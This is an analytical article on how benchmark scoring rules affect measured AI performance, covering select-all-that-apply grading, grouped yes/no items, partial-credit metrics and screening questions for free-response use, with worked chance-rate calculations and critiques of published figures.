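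Raman and colleagues write that most reasoning models follow this pattern, but their figures support it only for the DeepSeek models. QwQ-32B had a precision of 21% and a recall of 36%, and the smallest Phi-4 reasoning model had 41% and 31%. The figures for the two larger Phi-4 models are hard to interpret because they imply that the phrase was the correct answer in about 99% of the scored items, which doesn't match the design.

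A fuller control would give the model each question in four forms: without options, with the original options, with "none of the above" replacing a distractor, and with "none of the above" replacing the key. If the model writes the correct answer when there are no options but doesn't choose "none of the above" when that answer is missing, the problem is how it uses the options. If it can't write the answer but picks the key from the original list, its original score depended on seeing the options. Repeating the comparison on newly written questions would test for memorisation, because a drop in score caused by memorisation should be much smaller on questions the model can't have seen.

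None of these experiments uses all the controls, and the newest models tested, such as OpenAI's o3, date from spring 2025. The drops were generally smaller in models that reason at length, so the figures for older models probably overstate the effect on current ones.

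## Select all that apply, graded all or nothing: SATA-Bench

A select-all-that-apply item can have several correct options, and the test taker must find them all, usually without knowing how many there are. Under all-or-nothing grading, also called exact match, an answer earns the point only if it includes every correct option and no others. In one item from SATA-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in this format, the model must identify the topics of a news report that Bangladesh had passed on a tender for 100,000 tonnes of soft wheat. The options are wheat, barley, grain, retail, money supply and sugar, and the correct set is wheat and grain. A model scores zero if it selects only wheat, or if it selects barley along with wheat and grain.

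### How the number of correct options affects guessing

Each option is either in the correct set or not, so k options allow 2^k − 1 sets, leaving out the empty one. A test taker who guesses evenly among them succeeds with probability

1/(2^k − 1)

A random guess that selects at least one option has a 6.7% chance of being exactly right with four options and a 0.1% chance with ten. A test taker who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.7% on four-option items in this format, compared with 70% on ordinary four-option multiple choice.

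The chance rate rises when the test taker knows something about the number of correct options. If they know that exactly c of the k options are correct, only k!/(c!(k − c)!) sets remain to guess from.

| Options | Number unknown | At least two correct | Exactly two correct | Exactly three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

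Being able to predict how many options are correct helps a guesser almost as much as being told. SATA-Bench's news items have six options, of which at least two and an average of 2.36 are correct. At least 64% of these items must have exactly two correct options, because the average would otherwise be higher. Someone who always picked a random pair would get at least 4.3% of the items right, more than twice the 1.8% expected from guessing among all sets of two or more options.

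Elimination usually helps less in select-all-that-apply questions than in ordinary multiple choice. After ruling out two of four options, a guess succeeds half the time in ordinary multiple choice, but only a third of the time when the answer could be either remaining option or both. In SATA-Bench, however, models are told that every item has at least two correct options, so a model that has ruled out all but two can select both without guessing.

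### How SATA-Bench selected its questions

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 items drawn from six existing datasets. One dataset consists of questions about short passages. In the other five, the task is to choose the labels that fit a text: types of toxicity in web text, topics of Reuters stories, subject headings of biomedical articles, concepts in EU laws, and events in biotechnology news. Each item has between 3 and 15 options, of which about 3.6 are correct on average.

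The researchers drew the distractors for the news, law and biotechnology items at random from a larger pool of labels. This may create a shortcut, because the labels of one document tend to be related, like wheat and grain, while random labels usually aren't. A choices-only test would show how much the shortcut helps.

The researchers removed near-duplicates and items that were vaguely worded or too easy or too hard to read. They then measured how similar each item's correct options were in meaning to its distractors, and sampled across the range to get a mix of difficulties. Five people rated whether each item was clear. At least two annotators then checked the recorded answers of the remaining 1,650 items, and a third settled any disagreements.

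These annotators could see answers from four language models, although their instructions advised them to try each question first. The four models came from families that Xu and colleagues later tested, so any influence on the annotators would have favoured those families.

### What the models got wrong

Xu and colleagues tested 27 models, and OpenAI's o3 had the best exact-match score, 41.8%. The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of a model's selected options that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct options that the model selected.

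| | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Options selected, compared with the correct number | Items with the right number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 45.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.5% | 84.6% | 78.8% | −0.35 | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.2% | 87.6% | 75.3% | −0.46 | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.2% | 84.6% | 72.4% | −0.57 | 33.5% |
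| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 22.1% |
| Non-expert people | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 34.1% |

Most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B left out more than one correct option per item on average, which gave it high precision but a low score. GPT-4.1 selected almost exactly the right number on average, but only because items with too many selections balanced those with too few. It selected the right number on fewer than half of the items.

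When o3 selected the right number of options, it had the right set in 91% of cases, but these may simply be the items it found easy. A better way to test whether models fail mainly because they misjudge how many options are correct is to tell them the number. When Xu and colleagues did this with three models, the average exact-match score rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. The models still failed almost half of the items, so they often didn't know which options were correct either.

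In another experiment, the researchers split each item into several single-answer questions. An item with three correct and six wrong options became three questions, each with one of the correct options and all six wrong ones. The three models got every question right for 45.5% of the items, 12.5 percentage points more than in the original format. Blind guessing can't explain this gain, since it would get all three questions in this example right only 0.3% of the time.

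When instructed to consider each option in turn, the models selected even fewer options, and their average score fell to 30.5%. However, the prompt began with a request for "the best answer" among four candidates, which may itself have discouraged multiple selections. The prompt with five worked examples, which lowered the average to 28.4%, began the same way.

Xu and colleagues also report that models chose options at particular positions in the list too rarely. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models with the least position bias, but its recall for option M was 6.3 points below its average. Position may not be the cause, because only items with at least 13 options have an option M, and most of those items are about biomedicine or law.

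Claude 3 Haiku's exact-match score fell by 24 points when the researchers shuffled the options. They interpret this as reliance on position, but they had already shuffled the options when they built the benchmark, so a second shuffle should make no difference on average. A drop that large in one model could also come from a mistake in the rerun.

The newest models in the comparison date from spring 2025, so current ones could probably score above 41.8%. Newer models score higher on two other benchmarks with select-all items, although the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 51.9% exact match on the multiple-answer items of *MuseBench*, the test of audiovisual arts, where human experts scored 78%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus reached 83.2% on SPM-Bench, a 2026 set of 2,703 questions about microscope images.

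### Choice Funnel: one option at a time

Choice Funnel, which Xu and colleagues developed to improve these scores, turns one large choice into a series of small ones. It needs access to the probabilities that a model assigns to the option letters, so they tested it on seven open models of modest size. It works as follows:

1. The model sees the question and all the options, and the program reads the probability of each letter as the first word of the answer.
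2. The program corrects for the model's preference for certain letters by dividing each probability by the letter's usual probability, which it estimates by rearranging the options in a tenth of the questions.
3. It adds the option with the highest corrected value to the answer and removes it from the list.
4. After the first selection, it adds "none of the above" to the list and repeats the process.
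5. It stops when the model chooses "none of the above" or when the probability of the latest selection exceeds 90%.

The correction in step 2 can change which option the program selects. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.3, but usually gives them 0.4 and 0.2 regardless of content. Dividing each probability by its usual value gives 1.25 for A and 1.5 for B, so the program selects B.

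The reasoning behind the 90% rule is that several correct options share the probability at first, while the last correct option left can receive most of it. The opposite rule, stopping when the probability falls below the threshold, appears in one place in the paper, but the paper's algorithm and explanation both support the version above.

The table compares Choice Funnel with two simpler methods. One selects every option whose first-word probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The other asks a separate yes/no question about each option.

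| Model | Fixed threshold | Separate yes/no questions | Choice Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | 3.0% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.3% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 8B | 14.7% | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Bloomz 7B | 11.3% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2.1% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 8.9% | 0.1% | 14.4% |

Xu and colleagues report that Choice Funnel improved on separate yes/no questions by an average of 29.87% in relative terms, or 4.6 points in absolute terms, across the five models without special reasoning training. It also needed only about a third as many model calls, because it stops after finding what appears to be the last correct option.

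Most of the gain comes from the "none of the above" option. With that as the only stopping rule, Phi-3 scored 29.2% and Llama 19.5%, almost the same as with both rules. With only the probability threshold, they scored 3.8% and 0.9%. Bloomz was an exception and needed both rules to score above 12%. The models' success with "none of the above" is a little surprising, because many models are reluctant to choose it in ordinary items, but here it becomes correct in every item once the model has found all the correct options.

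Phi-3's score rose from 3% to 29% without any change to the model, so the first score was a poor measure of its knowledge. The larger and smaller models in the main comparison are hard to compare because the larger ones wrote out their reasoning and answers, while the small ones were scored with the threshold method.

### What the strict rule costs

All-or-nothing grading turns small error rates on individual options into large error rates on whole items. If a model judges each option correctly with probability r, and its errors are independent, it gets an item with k options right with probability r^k.

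| Accuracy per option | 4 options | 10 options | 15 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 4% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 21% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 46% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 86% |

A model with 90% accuracy per option gets 66% of four-option items fully right but only 35% of ten-option items, so scores from items of different lengths are not comparable. In SATA-Bench, the news items have six options and the biomedical and law items have 15. The same model would score 53% on the news items and 21% on the other two groups, and a reader could easily mistake the difference for weakness in biomedicine and law. Xu and colleagues found that no model exceeded 20% exact match on items with more than seven correct options, which is roughly what 90% accuracy per option would give on a 15-option item.

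Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads a law will probably misjudge several of its labels, which concentrates the errors in fewer items and leaves more items fully correct. With 90% accuracy on every option, the exact-match score could be anywhere from 60% to 90% on four-option items, and from 0% to 90% on ten-option items, depending on how the errors cluster. Exact match therefore can't be converted into accuracy per option without the verdict on each option, and benchmark makers should publish both scores, separately for each number of options.

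### Partial credit and set-based scores

Graders can soften the strict rule by giving credit for incomplete answers. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. Its partial-credit rule scores an answer by the share of correct options it selects, but gives zero if it also includes a wrong one. The F1 score, a common measure for comparing sets, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an answer with wrong selections or omissions can still earn some credit.

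Xiao and colleagues propose a stricter variant, SIP-F1. An exact match scores 1. Any other answer scores 0.6 times an adjusted F1 in which each wrong selection counts six times. If an answer contains t of the c correct options and f wrong ones, its precision and recall are

P = t/(t + 6f) and R = t/c

and its score is 0.6 × 2PR/(P + R). The table shows how the rules treat different answers when the correct set is A and B.

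| Answer | Exact match | Partial credit | F1 | SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| A, B, C and D | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Partial credit rewards cautious answers, while F1 rewards selecting too many options. Xiao and colleagues chose the settings of SIP-F1 so that any answer with a wrong option would score below an answer that selects only one correct option. This holds when two options are correct. When three are correct, selecting only one of them scores 0.30, the same as selecting all three plus a wrong option. When four are correct, selecting only one scores 0.24 and selecting all four plus a wrong option scores 0.34, so the intended order is reversed.

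Guessing earns points again under all three softer rules. If c of an item's k options are correct, a test taker who picks one option at random under the partial-credit rule has a c/k chance of earning 1/c, so the expected score is 1/k whatever the value of c. On four-option items that is 25%, the same as in ordinary multiple choice. The next table gives the expected scores of three blind strategies on a six-option item with two correct options.

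| Blind strategy | Exact match | Partial credit | F1 | SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random option | 0% | 16.7% | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| A random pair | 6.7% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 13.8% |
| All six options | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 8.6% |

With F1, selecting every option earns half the marks without any knowledge. Real models can also score well by selecting too many options. On MuseBench's game-art items, the video model LongVU found 92% of the correct options and had an F1 score of 67.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 59.6%. But LongVU selected so many wrong options that it got only 1.7% of the items exactly right, while Claude got 18.4%. Graders who use F1 should therefore report the score from selecting every option as a baseline.

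The scoring rule also affects how the top models rank. On SPM-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus had the best exact-match score, 83.2% against 79.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude led on partial credit, 91.2% to 86.5%. This suggests that when Claude missed the exact set, it more often left out correct options without adding wrong ones.

Claude also has the highest published SIP-F1 score, 93.6%, but that figure can't be right if the other numbers are correct. A model that matches 79.3% of the answers exactly and earns at most 0.6 on each of the rest can't score above 91.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score also exceeds the formula's maximum. The labels that Xiao and colleagues derive from these scores, such as "wise" and "gambling", are therefore doubtful.

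### Judging each option alone

In a related format, the model sees the question with one option at a time and judges whether that option is correct. The item counts as right only if every judgment is right. If the model guesses yes or no with equal probability, its chance of getting an item with k options right is 1/2^k, or 6.3% for four options. This is slightly below the select-all rate because the model can also reject every option.

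This removes comparisons between the options. It works for any question with a definite correct answer, including an ordinary four-option item with a single key. The model has to recognise the key and reject each distractor without knowing that exactly one option is correct. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o accepted 27% of MMLU's distractors. If a model had that error rate and its errors were independent, it would reject all three distractors on only 39% of the items.

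The format also avoids effects of position and list length, but it is very sensitive to a model's general readiness to say yes. When Xu and colleagues used separate yes/no questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B accepted 90% of the correct options, but only 40% of the options it accepted were correct, and it got just 0.1% of the complete sets right. The same model reached 14.4% with Choice Funnel, so its low score reflects a poorly placed threshold for saying yes as well as a lack of knowledge.

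The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge about viruses, uses a similar format. Reflection, an AI company, describes the test in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question has four to ten statements, and credit requires an exact match with the set of true ones. Experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images. An expert who judged each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would also score 21%, because one mistake loses all credit for a question. The experts' score is far above chance, which is between 0.1% and 6.7% depending on the number of statements.

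### Complete knowledge or a guess at what the examiner wants

Unlike single-answer items, select-all items can test whether someone knows all the correct answers. A doctor who knows one drug that interacts with a patient's medication may still harm the patient by overlooking another. When completeness matters this much, giving no credit for an incomplete answer is reasonable.

But the score also depends on how readily a model selects options. On SATA-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher precision than the older Claude 3 Sonnet, but selected fewer options and scored 4 points lower. On MuseBench, the larger of two InternVL3 models scored 47% on single-answer items after adjustment for guessing, compared with 29% for the smaller one, but only 14% on multiple-answer items, compared with 20%. Either difference could reflect a gap in knowledge that only complete answers reveal, or just a difference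 in how readily the models select options. Reporting precision and recall alongside exact match helps distinguish these explanations.

Scores also depend on the examiner's conventions. In the Bangladesh item, a reader who selects only wheat has understood the report but hasn't guessed that the broader category also counts. Telling the test taker how many options are correct removes some of this uncertainty. On long lists it adds little to the chance rate, which is only 0.8% for three correct options out of ten. But the model can then rank the options and take the top three without deciding whether each one is correct.

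Select-all items also need a more accurate answer key. In an ordinary multiple-choice item, a debatable distractor does little harm if the correct answer is clearly better. In a select-all item, every option must be clearly correct or incorrect, because one wrong entry in the key gives the correct response a score of zero. If each entry has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole key is right for 92% of four-option items but only 82% of ten-option items.

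Some labels are hard to defend under all-or-nothing grading. SATA-Bench's toxicity labels come from a program that scores each half of a text from 0 to 1, and a label applies if the two scores add up to more than 1.5. A text at 1.49 and one at 1.51 therefore have different correct answers although they are about equally toxic. Human review can catch some bad labels, but reviewers sometimes disagree. When experts answered a sample of MuseBench items, they agreed on 87% of the single-answer items but on the exact set of answers for only 69% of the multiple-answer items.

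## Yes/no questions grouped so that every answer must be right

On a yes/no test, a model that favours one answer can score above the 50% chance rate if that answer is more common. In *Q-Bench+* (2024), a test of low-level vision such as noticing distortions in a picture, 62% of the yes/no questions have the answer "yes", so a program that always said "yes" would score 62% on them.

Many models lean towards either "yes" or "no". All the models in *Q-Bench+* were more accurate on questions whose correct answer was "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences, such as whether someone who will probably be at a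 party might be there. Some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

*Q-Bench+* corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, which lowers the always-yes program's score to 50%. Hasan and colleagues use the lower of the two accuracies instead, which lowers it to 0. Only 9 of their 29 models beat chance on this measure.

Grouping applies the same idea to individual items. The test asks several linked questions and grades them all or nothing. Suppose that "yes" is correct for m questions in a group and "no" for the other n. A guesser who says "yes" with probability y, independently each time, gets the whole group right with probability

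y^m × (1 − y)^n

Guessing by fair coin flip gets every answer in a group right 25% of the time for two questions, 6.25% for four and 3.13% for five. Always giving the same answer scores zero on a group if its correct answers include both "yes" and "no".

### Human cognitive tests rebuilt as groups

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, used grouping to turn 20 visual tests from a 1976 battery for people into a benchmark called VisFactor. Its 3,046 queries make up 808 scored items. These are the main changes:

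- Seven subtests had five options per item. The model now gets one yes/no query for each option, which lowers the stated chance rate from 20% to 3.13%.
- In the card rotation test, the model judges whether each of eight shapes is a rotated copy of a target or a mirror image. All eight judgments now count as one item, with a stated chance rate of 0.39%.
- Three subtests ask whether two figures match. The model now gets the statement, its negation, and both again with the figures swapped, for a stated chance rate of 6.25%.
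- In the map test, the model names the building that the shortest route between two points passes. It must now give the right building in both directions, which lowers the stated chance rate from 10% to 1%.

The average chance rate over all 20 subtests fell from 22.47% to 2.89%. Yuan and colleagues have since tested models released as late as spring 2026. The table shows the two best of the 39 models and the average score of the university students who took a sample of the same items.

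| Subtest | Queries per item | Stated chance rate | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pictures | 5 | 3.13% | 39.6% | 46.9% | 91.7% |
| Choosing a path | 5 | 3.13% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
| Card rotations | 8 | 0.39% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 83.3% |
| Cube comparisons | 4 | 6.25% | 57.1% | 59.5% | 98.3% |
| Map planning | 2 | 1.00% | 87.5% | 35.0% | 96.7% |
| All 20 subtests | – | 2.89% | 55.9% | 54.0% | 78.8% |

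Grouping makes scores look much lower. GPT-5.5 got 88.1% of the single card judgments right but only 10 of the 20 items completely right. Its 19 errors all fell in the other 10 items. If the errors had been independent, it would have gotten about 36% of the items completely right, so its errors were concentrated on certain cards.

Yuan and colleagues find it odd that most models score between 30% and 60% on identical pictures, a task that people should either manage almost perfectly or fail entirely. The grouping explains much of this, because if errors are independent, a model that gets 79% to 90% of single queries right will score in that range. Single-query accuracy would still be a poor measure, because the correct answer to four of the five queries is "no". A model that always answers "no" would get 80% of the queries right without completing any item.

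### Guessers who don't flip coins

The stated chance rates assume that the model guesses each answer independently and with equal probability, but other strategies do better. The table compares three strategies. In the last column, the guesser makes one guess about the underlying fact and answers every query to match it.

| Group | Even, independent guesses | "Yes" at the best fixed rate | One guess applied throughout |
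|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions with opposite answers | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Five options, one correct | 3.1% | 8.2% | 20% |
| Statement, negation, and both with the figures swapped | 6.3% | 6.3% | 50% |
| Route in both directions, ten buildings | 1% | – | 10% |

A guesser who knows that one option in five is correct, but answers each query separately, does best to say "yes" a fifth of the time. The chance of getting all five answers right is then 0.2 × 0.8^4, or 8.2%. A guesser who sees all five queries together can pick one option and say "yes" only to that one, which brings the chance rate back to 20%, the same as in ordinary multiple choice. VisFactor sends the queries separately, but in some subtests the picture shows all five options every time, so a model could still pick the same option each time.

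The chance rate rises most when the answers follow logically from each other. If matches and mismatches are equally common, a model that guesses whether two cubes match, then answers all four versions of the question consistently with that guess, is right half the time. Yuan and colleagues measured how often models contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to a statement and its negation. On the cube test, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max did this in only 2.4% of cases and scored exactly 50%, which is eight times the stated chance rate but no better than consistent guessing.

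GPT-5.5 also rarely contradicted itself on cubes (4.8%). Its score of 57.1% becomes 54% when adjusted for a chance rate of 6.25%, but only 14% when adjusted for 50%. With 42 items, that score isn't clearly better than consistent guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 59.5% is stronger evidence of ability. It contradicted itself in a sixth of cases, so it got at least 7 items wrong, and consistent guessing on the other 35 would have given it a score of only about 42%.

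The route question has a similar weakness. Reversing the direction leaves the map and the answer unchanged, so a model that picks the most prominent building both times gets both right 10% of the time. With 40 items, GPT-4.1's score of 17.5% could easily come from a true rate of 10%, even though it is far above a chance rate of 1%.

Models don't always guess this well. In the path test, all five boxes are visible and picking one would earn 20%, but 22 of the 39 models scored 0 and the best scored 15.6%. If a guesser used the best of these strategies on every subtest, the average chance rate would be about 13%, well above the stated 2.89% but below the original 22.47%.

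### The same question about two images

*MME* (2023), a benchmark for models that read images, asks two questions about each picture, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". Its stricter score, accuracy+, requires both answers to be right and has a stated chance rate of 25%.

This pairing stops a model that always answers "yes", but not one that relies on common sense. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives the example of an *MME* question about whether the image contains a black giraffe, which a model can answer without the image. For *MME* questions about whether an artwork exists as a painting, the answer is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and for those about whether one exists as furniture, it is always "no". A model can pass such pairs by answering "yes" for likely things and "no" for unlikely ones.

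*NaturalBench* asks the same two questions about two images. The answer to each question changes with the image, and the two questions have different answers for the same image. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance after being fine-tuned on the questions and answers without the images. The benchmark has 7,600 English question-image combinations in 1,900 groups of four. The table gives the results at each level of strictness.

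| | Single answers | One question, both images | One image, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, independent guesses | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 56.2% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |

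BLIP-2 scored above chance on single answers but below chance on groups, because models often give the same answer regardless of the image. o3's group score is almost exactly what independent errors would produce (0.861^4 = 55%).

*NaturalBench* also reports how well the models would do without this leaning. For each group, the researchers moved the cut-off between a model's probabilities for the two possible answers until the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Part of the gain comes from easier guessing, because only six patterns have two answers of each kind, and the chance rate is therefore higher, at 16.7%. After adjustment for guessing, the score still rises from 37% to 71%. GPT-4o's probabilities often showed correctly which image fitted the question better, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. The researchers note that a model that sees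 only one image and one question can't make this correction.

### Matching two images with two captions

*Winoground* (2022) applies similar grouping to image-caption matching instead of yes/no questions. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order. The model scores how well each caption fits each image. To pass an item, it must prefer the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance rate as 1/4 for either requirement alone and 1/6 for both together. The combined rate is higher than the 1/16 expected from independent requirements because both compare the same four scores. An item passes only if the two correct combinations score highest, and under random scoring each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to take the top two places.

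Some models do worse than that. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 8.75% for CLIP and 10.75% for SigLIP 2, two models that compare images with text. CLIP picked the right caption for both images in 31.25% of the items, but the right image for both captions in 11%. The gap could arise if one image scores higher than the other with either caption.

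In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the group score underestimates models. Each caption belongs to exactly one image, so they compare only the total scores of the correct and reversed matchings. This raised SigLIP-B16's score from 10.25% to 67% and GPT-4.1's from 69.75% to 91.38%.

Only two matchings are possible, so the chance rate rises from 16.7% to 50%. After adjusting for chance, SigLIP-B16 goes from −8% to 34% and GPT-4.1 from 64% to 83%. The models were more capable than the stricter rule showed, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Zhu and colleagues also write that GPT-4.1 has passed the estimated human score of 85.5%. That estimate comes from the original benchmark, so GPT-4.1 was scored under an easier rule than people were.

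### Choosing the partner question

A good partner question needs the same knowledge as the original but has a different answer, and both answers should seem equally likely to someone who lacks that knowledge. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes having experts make small changes to existing test items to build groups of such questions, called contrast sets. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives an example with two plant genera, Marsilea and Brabejum. One question asks which has more species, and the other asks which has fewer. A model that has only learned to connect "Marsilea" with "more" would choose Marsilea both times and fail the pair.

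Even with this pair, someone who guesses whether Marsilea has more species, and then reasons correctly from that guess, passes half the time. Pairing the original with a question about a separate fact would lower that rate, but would also test additional knowledge.

Negating a question is an easy way to create a paired question with the opposite answer, but it can test grammar more than the subject. Hasan and colleagues found that replacing "incorrect" with "not correct" could change accuracy dramatically, and gaps between questions with the same meaning reached 64 points. A question that begins "Is it not correct that" can also sound as if the speaker expects a "yes". A model that can tell that two cubes match may therefore still fail VisFactor's negated versions. Changing the image or a fact in the question, as *NaturalBench* does, avoids this problem.

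The change must reverse the answer. The *NaturalBench* team looked for pairs of similar photographs that CLIP or another model had matched with the wrong captions, and ChatGPT wrote questions meant to have opposite answers for the two images. In the first batch, annotators discarded about 800 of 2,000 pairs because one caption could describe both images. For every remaining question and image, two annotators chose between the two answers and "unanswerable", and the team kept the question only if both chose the correct answer. One rejected question was whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, which was true in both photographs.

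Well-chosen pairs give information that single answers don't. A model that gets 75% of single answers right could get both answers right in anywhere from 50% to 75% of pairs, and would do so in about 56% if its errors fell at random. Johnson and Marasović compare such a model, which gets 55% of pairs right, with one that gets 65% of single answers and 45% of pairs right. The first scores higher on both measures, but the second gets more pairs right than the roughly 42% expected if its correct answers fell at random. When it gets one answer in a pair right, it therefore gets the other right more often than chance would predict.

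### Fewer scored items, and wrong labels

Grouping leaves fewer units to score, so results are coarser. VisFactor's 160 card judgments become 20 items worth 5 points each. At GPT-5.5's score of 50%, the standard error is 11 points, compared with under 3 points for its accuracy on single judgments if these are independent. Comparing the two errors directly overstates the loss of precision, because at this level a 1-point change in single-answer accuracy moves the grouped score by about 3 points.

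The loss is more serious for weak models. Thirty of the 39 models scored 0 on card rotations, although their accuracy on single judgments ranged from 42.5% to 61%. Most were probably guessing, but the grouped score can't separate them from any that had a little ability.

A bias toward "yes" or "no" can also hide what a model knows. In all three subtests that use negation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer to every statement and its negation, so it scored 0 on each subtest. Yuan and colleagues use this to explain why it finished behind a smaller model from the same family. The zeros show that its answers were useless in this format, but they are little evidence of how well it perceives images. Reporting accuracy on individual questions alongside the group score, separately for those whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", would help distinguish answer bias from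 poor perception.

Wrong labels are most harmful when the answers in a group depend on separate facts, as in select-all items, because each extra label adds another chance of an error that spoils the whole group. When the labels all follow from one fact, as in the four versions of a cube comparison, a mistake about that fact makes all four labels wrong but spoils only one item.

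## Which questions can be asked without their options

Grouping and all-or-nothing grading make guessing harder, but they still show the model the candidate answers. A free-response test gives the model only the question stem, so there are no options to compare or eliminate. Many multiple-choice items can't be converted to this format unchanged, because their stems have no single definite answer without the options. Estimates of the share of MMLU-Pro questions that work without options range from under 30% to almost 60%, depending on the screening method. Benchmark makers can discard or rewrite the other questions, but either choice changes what the test measures.

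### How a stem depends on its options

Option dependence takes several forms:

- "Which of the following statements is true?" leaves nothing to answer once the statements are gone. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) give an MMLU question of this kind as an example in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*.
- "Goya created this work while" is an unfinished sentence that could end with a place, a job or an illness. It comes from an image question that Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Beyond Multiple Choice*.
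- "Which of these planets is the largest?" asks for a comparison among the listed options. If the list is Mars, Venus and Earth, the key is Earth, but anyone who sees only the stem will answer Jupiter.
- "Which of these is a prime number?" has infinitely many right answers, and the key is just the one on the list.
- "What is a wolf?" leaves the wanted level of detail open. A mammal, a predator and a wild relative of the dog are all correct, and only the options show which kind of answer the examiner has in mind.

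Sometimes the correct answer refers to the other options. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) selects questions that can also be asked in other forms, such as fill-in-the-blank, and rejects any with an option like "all of the above" or "A and B".

Legal questions often combine an answer with a reason. Raman and colleagues mention an item on whether a state court should look to federal or state law, where each option names one of the two and says why. A free-form answer could name the right law but give a reason that matches none of the options. If the grader ignores the reason, only two answers are possible and a guess is right half the time.

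Removing the options doesn't always remove guessing. Some MMLU items give two statements and ask whether each is true, so there are four possible answers with or without a list. In WinoGrande, the model has to choose which of two people or things mentioned in a sentence fills a blank. Myrzakhan and colleagues treated all 1,267 WinoGrande questions as naturally open and kept them, but a model that picks one of the two at random would still be right about half the time.

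The wording of a stem doesn't reliably show whether the question needs its options. "Which of the following best describes the structure that collects urine in the body?" mentions the options but has an obvious answer, the bladder. "The element (4, 2) of Z12 × Z8 has order" is an unfinished sentence, but its only correct ending is 12. Myrzakhan and colleagues included both stems in their screening prompt, with scores of 5 and 7 out of 10.

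### Screening by language model, by text rule and by hand

Myrzakhan and colleagues started with 41,955 questions from nine benchmarks. GPT-4 classified each question, based on its stem, as answerable or not answerable without the options. The researchers then checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected questions. About 5% of the accepted ones were unsuitable, and about 40% of the rejected ones were usable. GPT-4 had often rejected these usable questions because their stems contained a phrase such as "Which of". So in a second stage, GPT-4 rated the rejected questions from 1 to 10, and the researchers excluded those rated below 5. This left about 23,800 questions, or 57% of the original set.

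Myrzakhan and colleagues also quote the 5% error rate for the finished set, but their check came before the second stage, which readmitted questions that GPT-4 had first rejected, so the true rate must be higher. HellaSwag supplied 3,915 of the accepted questions, or 16%. They later dropped it from their leaderboard because many continuations of a text can make sense.

Raman and colleagues found that many unsuitable questions also remained in the other parts of the set, so they added two text rules. One removes stems containing any of about a dozen phrases, including "which of the following", "which statement" and "which is the most". The other removes stems that are unfinished sentences, such as "While training the rats, the trainers have to be". After both rules, 62.81% of the set remained. They applied the same rules to MMLU-Pro.

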